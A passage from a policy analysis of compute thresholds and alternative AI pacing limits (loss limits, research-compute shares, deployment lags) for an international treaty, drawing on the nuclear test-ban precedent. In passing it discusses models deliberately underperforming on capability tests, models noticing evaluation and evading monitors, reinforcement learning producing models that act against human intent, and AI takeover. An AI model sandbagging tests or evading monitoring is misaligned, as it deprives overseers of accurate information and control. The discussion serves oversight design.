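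The parties could try to prevent this by writing the threshold's purpose into the treaty, but they would then have the argument that agreeing on a number had let them avoid. If they leave the purpose out, and a review ends without agreement, the result depends on the treaty's default rule. If the number stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, the default favours the party that wants the weakest limit, because better algorithms weaken the limit every year.

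The case for agreeing on a number first is still fairly strong for a trigger, because even if the first review fails, the parties will have spent several years declaring runs and learning how to inspect each other. The case is weaker for a cap, which may require a state to give up valuable models in exchange for protection that declines unless its rivals later agree to renew it.

### What nuclear testing suggests

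The closest precedent for a numerical limit of this kind is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield was only a proxy for the threat each side feared, which also depended on the number and accuracy of the other's weapons. But seismographs in other countries can record an underground explosion.

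People could support the limit for different reasons. Those who wanted to end all testing could treat it as a first step, and the text committed both governments to keep negotiating towards that goal. Weapons designers could tolerate it because most of their work could continue. The United States later developed the B83, a 1.2-megaton bomb with a yield eight times the limit, by testing it at reduced yield. AI developers similarly use small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

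Measuring yield proved harder than agreeing on a limit. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than through the rock in Nevada, so analysts who applied a formula from Nevada overestimated Soviet yields. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but other experts thought the seismic evidence was consistent with compliance. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and the two then agreed on stricter verification. The treaty came into force in December 1990, although both governments had said they would respect the limit from 1976.

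Treaty inspectors who estimate compute from outside a data centre could make a similar mistake if they assume the wrong utilisation or number format. The 1974 negotiators allowed for some error by recording an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A compute treaty could include a comparable tolerance, but a state that learned to use it would effectively have a higher limit.

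The 150-kiloton limit never changed, and negotiators had little technical reason to change it, because a kiloton measured the same explosive energy in 1990 as in 1974. The dispute over purpose returned when governments considered stricter limits. They did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The precedent supports the claim that rivals can agree on a number without sharing a purpose, but it is weak evidence that such an agreement would survive repeated revision.

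The 1963 talks stalled over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, although the United States had once asked for twenty. To illustrate the difference, suppose instruments record 70 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test, three inspections have a 20% chance of finding at least one, and seven have a 42% chance.

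Seismologists could make that calculation more realistic, but they could not say whether a 20% chance was enough. That depended on how much a secret test would matter and how much spying the host was willing to risk. Setting the level of a compute cap requires the same kind of judgement.

### How many models each number would cover

A threshold also determines how much work inspectors have. Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and only two had used more than 10^26. They forecast the following totals for the end of 2028:

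| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year. It also assumes that developers use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and that the division between large and small models follows the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The median forecast implies an average of about three new models a month above 10^25 FLOP, with more in later years. A testing agency could probably test that many.

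Raising the threshold tenfold only halves the median total, because most of the growth occurs among the largest models. A regulator that chose 10^26 FLOP to keep its workload small would delay the increase by a few years at most.

The totals are uncertain. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so their medians may be too low. But they may instead be too high, since Anthropic's December disclosure showed that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind its models. The total for a treaty could also be higher than the one for the EU, whose rules don't apply to models trained and released only elsewhere, such as in China. A treaty that included China would cover those, and might cover models that no company ever releases.

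Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 such models a year. A threshold set relative to the largest run would suit an agency with a fixed staff, or a government that mainly wants to watch the leaders. It would work badly for preventing misuse, because a model would leave the group when developers trained larger ones but would remain just as useful to an attacker.

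### The American dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The choice between these two numbers became a political issue in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had accepted California's 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, but its June framework lowered this to 10^25. A developer would be covered only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later.

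David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, challenged the lower number on 17 October, asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. His post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), responded to a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

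David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that established laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers, and so would gain an advantage. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If testing a model cost $5 million, a hypothetical figure, that would be 0.5% of a $1 billion annual research budget but about 70% of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler gave as the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run in 2024. A compute threshold alone is therefore a poor way to spare small companies, and it gets worse as chips become cheaper.

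But under Anthropic's published framework, the financial test would exempt most of the companies he wants to protect. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would not be covered, however large its training runs. His objection applies if the bill in Congress lacks a similar test, or if many more companies later grow past the financial limits.

His comparison with the frontier also looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many commercially important models used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. The strongest models may still be near 10^27, but that wouldn't make the threshold too low, since it has to cover the models that could do serious harm, not only the largest.

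Sacks also objects to the kind of regulation a threshold would trigger. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he warns of long queues for testing and approval, and of a disadvantage against China, which he expects to refuse the same constraints. The article's counterexample is San Francisco, which regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that competition can survive regulation, though restaurants don't compete with a foreign rival exempt from the rules.

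Congress may be moving towards using compute or similar criteria as a filter and leaving decisions to evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

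A treaty that bound China would answer Sacks's concern about foreign competition but make his concern about small developers harder to meet. Anthropic's financial test works because American companies keep accounts that a regulator can demand. A state laboratory may have no AI revenue, and its research budget may be secret. If a treaty exempted developers with low revenue and spending, a government could place its most ambitious training run in an organisation that appeared to qualify. The parties would probably have to apply the threshold to every developer, including the small companies that a domestic law could exempt.

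## Ways to update, supplement or replace the threshold

Any fixed threshold on training operations will allow more capable models every year. The parties could lower the threshold on a schedule, combine it with another measurement, or limit something else. The table compares five options.

| Option | What it limits | What inspectors must see | Aim it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling threshold | Training operations, on a schedule | Chips and how long they run | Loss of control |
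| Effective-compute threshold | Operations, adjusted for each developer's efficiency | Training methods | Loss of control |
| Compute trigger followed by tests | What a finished model can do | The model | Misuse |
| Loss limit | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | The model before its later training | Loss of control |
| Limit on research share | Compute spent on improving models | Records of all work on the chips | Race and loss of control |

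### A threshold that falls every year

The parties could set the limit by a formula:

T(t) = T₀ × g^(−t)

T₀ is the limit when the treaty takes effect, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that the parties expect. If g is 6, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^22 in about 2.6 years.

If the threshold is a fixed number, a government that prefers a weak limit can block every revision. A formula prevents this by tightening the limit automatically unless all parties agree to stop it. But the parties have to choose g, the assumed yearly rate of algorithmic progress, in advance, and estimates range from less than twofold to sixfold. If the treaty assumes threefold progress and the real figure is sixfold, the effective compute it permits doubles every year. If it assumes sixfold and the real figure is threefold, the permitted effective compute halves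 every year, and the cap soon forbids much weaker models than the parties intended.

A falling threshold also has a practical floor. The MIRI draft lets anyone own an unregistered cluster of up to 16 H100 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Once the cap is below that level, someone could break it within a year on hardware that inspectors have no record of. The time this takes depends on where the cap starts:

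| Starting cap | Years to reach 2 × 10^23 FLOP if g is 3 | If g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Once the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP, those 16 chips can exceed it in 18 days, and many university departments and small companies own that much hardware. The MIRI draft requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP so that inspectors can watch for better algorithms. A cap of 10^22 would eliminate that range unless the lower threshold also fell a hundredfold, to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in three days.

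A schedule therefore works for a few years. After that, the treaty has to require registration of much smaller clusters or, as the MIRI draft does, restrict research.

Some governments may instead want to raise the threshold because defences have improved, because the models it covers have proved harmless, or because they want advance notice of a rival's largest runs and have little use for reports on small ones. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that follows them rises 16-fold in two years. A threshold that follows a fixed capability falls 36-fold over the same period if efficiency grows sixfold a year. Two governments that began with the same threshold, one tracking the largest runs and the other a fixed capability, would then want thresholds 576 times apart.

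### Adjusting for efficiency, or testing the model

A schedule applies the same g to everyone, although some developers train more efficiently than others. An effective-compute threshold would multiply each developer's operations by that developer's efficiency. To measure this efficiency, an auditor could train a small model with the developer's method and find how much compute a published reference method needs to reach the same loss. If the reference method needs three times as much, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP for that developer.

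This would remove the main reward for finding better algorithms under a cap, since a more efficient method would save money without allowing a stronger model. It would suit a government worried about loss of control, but a state ahead in algorithms would lose its advantage and so might refuse.

The auditor has to see the developer's best training methods, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. A state could show inspectors an ordinary method and keep the better one for a hidden run. Small tests can also mislead even when everyone is honest. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, an auditor who had tested the Transformer only at small scale could have underestimated how much compute it saved in a typical 2023 run by a factor of more than 40.

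Testing the finished model avoids the need to measure efficiency. Developers would report any run above a compute threshold, and the restrictions on the model would depend on its test results. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors score companies' internal models on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. A company might deliberately train its model to do badly on the tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested skill and having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it.

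Those checks require the model's parameters and the company's records. An American regulator could demand both from an American company. But a government that gave a rival's inspectors enough access to fine-tune its best model would run a serious risk of the rival copying it, unless the tests took place in a facility both sides trusted. The private tests are sensitive too, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one.

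Tests are best suited to the aim of preventing misuse, because they come too late to stop a model that is dangerous during training. They also do not cover models below the compute threshold.

If a government could run it well, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a system that limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum for that chance. Their example maximum is about 1% a month for each company. Three companies at that level for 18 months would run a combined risk of about 42%, close to the 40% they suppose the United States could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China. They call the figure enormously high, but chose it because they think going at full speed would be worse.

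The limit is attractive because a company could meet it by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. But the estimates are judgements, and there is an incentive to produce low ones. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a government could also use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Rival governments could likewise use them to accuse each other, and would have no shared court to settle the dispute.

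### Limits on pretraining loss

Compute is an input to training, so measuring it misses improvements in algorithms. Pretraining loss measures a result of training, and it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

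Pachocki further argues that modern AI mostly consists of training a compressor on a very large body of data. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. In his view, most methods that look like separate inventions just use the intelligence this training produces.

The loss on a test text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

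where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up over all N tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's own code means that it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.69 would mean 50%.

That second figure is close to the loss window, about 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well there and models to notice more often when someone is testing them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage.

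He therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The proposal resembles a treaty cap that the parties raise as safety research succeeds, except that it caps loss.

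There might be little time to agree on a change to the threshold. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February. Crossing Pachocki's window would take 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later rate.

#### Comparing one developer with another

Loss per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of computer code equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,500, the first has a loss per token of 0.9 and the second 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit on loss than they are.

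Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for this if everyone used the same test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to Pachocki, suggests that a third party could prepare a shared text fairly easily. Mowshowitz adds that comparisons between laboratories needn't matter at first, because the change between a laboratory's successive models is already informative.

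Pachocki himself raised three other difficulties with a limit on loss. A given loss doesn't correspond to a particular dangerous ability that a company could test for. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows how much loss even a perfect predictor would have, so nobody can tell how much improvement remains below a proposed limit.

#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports his three objections to using loss as a limit.

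The first is that such a limit misses reinforcement learning, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The second is that developers could easily evade a loss limit by changing the training to raise the model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Any competent auditor would notice that, but subtler versions probably exist.

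Under a loss limit, companies would try to make their models look worse than they are, which is usually easier than making them look better, as they try to do on ordinary benchmarks. A compute limit is harder to cheat in this way, because a developer who uses fewer operations with the same method gets a weaker model.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out ability the company had hidden. In some cases it would still be hard to tell whether a company had cheated. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, but the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction would then understate what it had learned.

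Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intent. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to prevent loss of control could make each new model less safe, even while pretraining improved more slowly.

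As an alternative, Kaplan proposes tracking loss along with the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric".

Kaplan's measures fit the loss-of-control aim better than loss alone does, since a system that can evade monitoring and speed up its successor's development is close to what that aim is meant to prevent. But they are harder for an outsider to check. When Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads, it relied on ratings from its own models. A rival government would have no reason to accept that estimate, and a model that is good at evading monitors might also be good at hiding this ability from a test.

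#### The overhang of unused algorithms

Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. On 2 December they judged it "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

Their main worry, apart from gaming, is that companies under a loss limit would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't fully use. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same point. Better algorithms would only reduce the compute needed to train a model at the limit, and the rest of the gain would accumulate. If efficiency triples every year and the limit lasts two years, a company that then ignored it could train a model with nine times the effective compute it could have used at the start, without buying more chips. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the factor is 36. A compute cap, by contrast,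 lets developers use each better algorithm right away, so capability rises gradually while the cap is in force.

Someone could also steal the unused algorithms and use them outside the agreement. Training a model at the limit takes less compute each year, so a secret project needs fewer chips to exceed it. This makes a loss limit harder to verify over time, much like a falling compute threshold.

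Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good, which may never happen if governments keep the limit or lift it gradually. Nearly every method of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang anyway. They expect companies could amend a first standard once people saw how others gamed it. They would much prefer a version that also limited progress in pretraining algorithms, though that would require monitoring research.

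Their more serious doubt is whether a loss limit would slow the developments they fear. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably help build stronger ones despite the limit.

### Limits on the share of compute used for research

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs is much less effective than slowing software progress. To slow software progress, a rule has to cover the many experiments that lead up to a large run. Larsen and Dean propose doing this by limiting how much of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable.

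The company logs every job on its chips. For each research job, it records the owner, the chip type, the number of chip-hours, and the code and datasets used. The company converts the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories with the help of AI. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research. An independent auditor checks the report.

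Their illustration has a company cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20%:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips and can earn more from customers, which makes the scheme easier to accept than a ban on large runs. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

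A percentage limit weakens as the company's total compute grows. Cutting research's share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's stock of chips grows fourfold a year, its researchers will have as much compute as before in about ten months. To keep research slow, the parties would have to lower the percentage every year or limit the absolute amount. The chips that serve customers also become an overhang, since the company could return them to research if the agreement ended.

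#### How far an auditor could trust the figures

Larsen and Dean say the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a declared share of 20% might really be 26%. That error is tolerable against a starting point of 66%, but would matter much more under a cap of 5%.

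A company could, without lying outright, have research done on someone else's chips or class capabilities research as another kind of work. These are two of the evasions they worry about most.

The second is hard to prevent because nobody has a precise definition of capabilities research. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and a better research assistant. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They want a narrower rule so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety research and on giving the public access to models. They accept that it will misclassify some work, and would rather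 count harmless projects as capabilities research than miss projects that do advance capabilities.

They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable if progress depends on large experiments, but Barnett found that researchers could have developed half of the improvements in his catalogue with eight H100 chips. A company could do much of that work within any percentage a treaty is likely to set.

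Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the definition. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with a few approved exceptions. Without the exceptions, companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the results with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on improving capabilities. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, since otherwise a friendly customer could do the research for them.

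#### Keeping new models out of research

Another of their options is to leave the percentages alone and restrict which models may help with AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it that way. A nine-month delay matters more the faster AI is improving, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development may find the rule easy to accept. The public might also get to use a new model before the company's own researchers could.

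elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The cap slows research at once, while the delay does more later. An auditor enforcing the delay has to see what a company's models are working on and decide whether it counts as AI research, so it requires at least as much access as the percentages do.

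### Which schemes could work between rival states

Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. They conclude that one country acting alone can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades. They think broadly similar rules could work in both settings, but rules within one country have help that a treaty would lack.

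Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where false statements are punishable, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in something like a financial disclosure. An executive who lied would risk legal penalties, and an employee could report the lie. A government, however, can order its own laboratory to falsify the logs and imprison anyone who objects. The 6% error estimate applies to companies, and there is no comparable estimate for a state. Lifland and colleagues expect that an international version would need hardware-based checks, such as taps on data-centre networks, and that the two governments would find it harder to agree on auditors than Washington would to choose them alone.

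Equal percentages would also have very unequal effects. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, writes that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries limited capabilities research to 20% of their compute, American researchers would still have almost twice as much as China owns in total. An equal absolute limit would remove that advantage, so Washington would probably object and Beijing might agree. Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower research because its real strength is the quantity of its compute, which it could still use to run AI throughout its economy.

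A loss limit might work as a promise between American companies that already share an auditor. Under a treaty between states, inspectors would have to run the rival's model on a test text, and the rival could give them an older model. To rule out a substitution, they would have to follow the model from the start of training and know that no other large run was under way. They would then have most of the information they needed to enforce a compute limit.

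The same is true of the other schemes. Lifland points out that someone could cheat on almost any of them by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors can't see, so nearly all of them require a full inventory of chips and some knowledge of what each one is doing. A treaty could add these schemes to a count of compute, but it would still need the count.

A research limit between rivals probably has the best chance if it is crude and sorts data centres instead of projects. Lifland and colleagues mention "inference-only retrofitting", which means altering a data centre so that its chips can run existing models but can't train new ones. If inspectors could confirm the alteration, they wouldn't have to read logs or decide what counts as safety research. They would still have to find out whether the models running there were doing AI research, and nobody has shown that the alteration would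 withstand a government determined to reverse it.

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the parties turn the data centres back on, so he thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if the tools were closer to ready.
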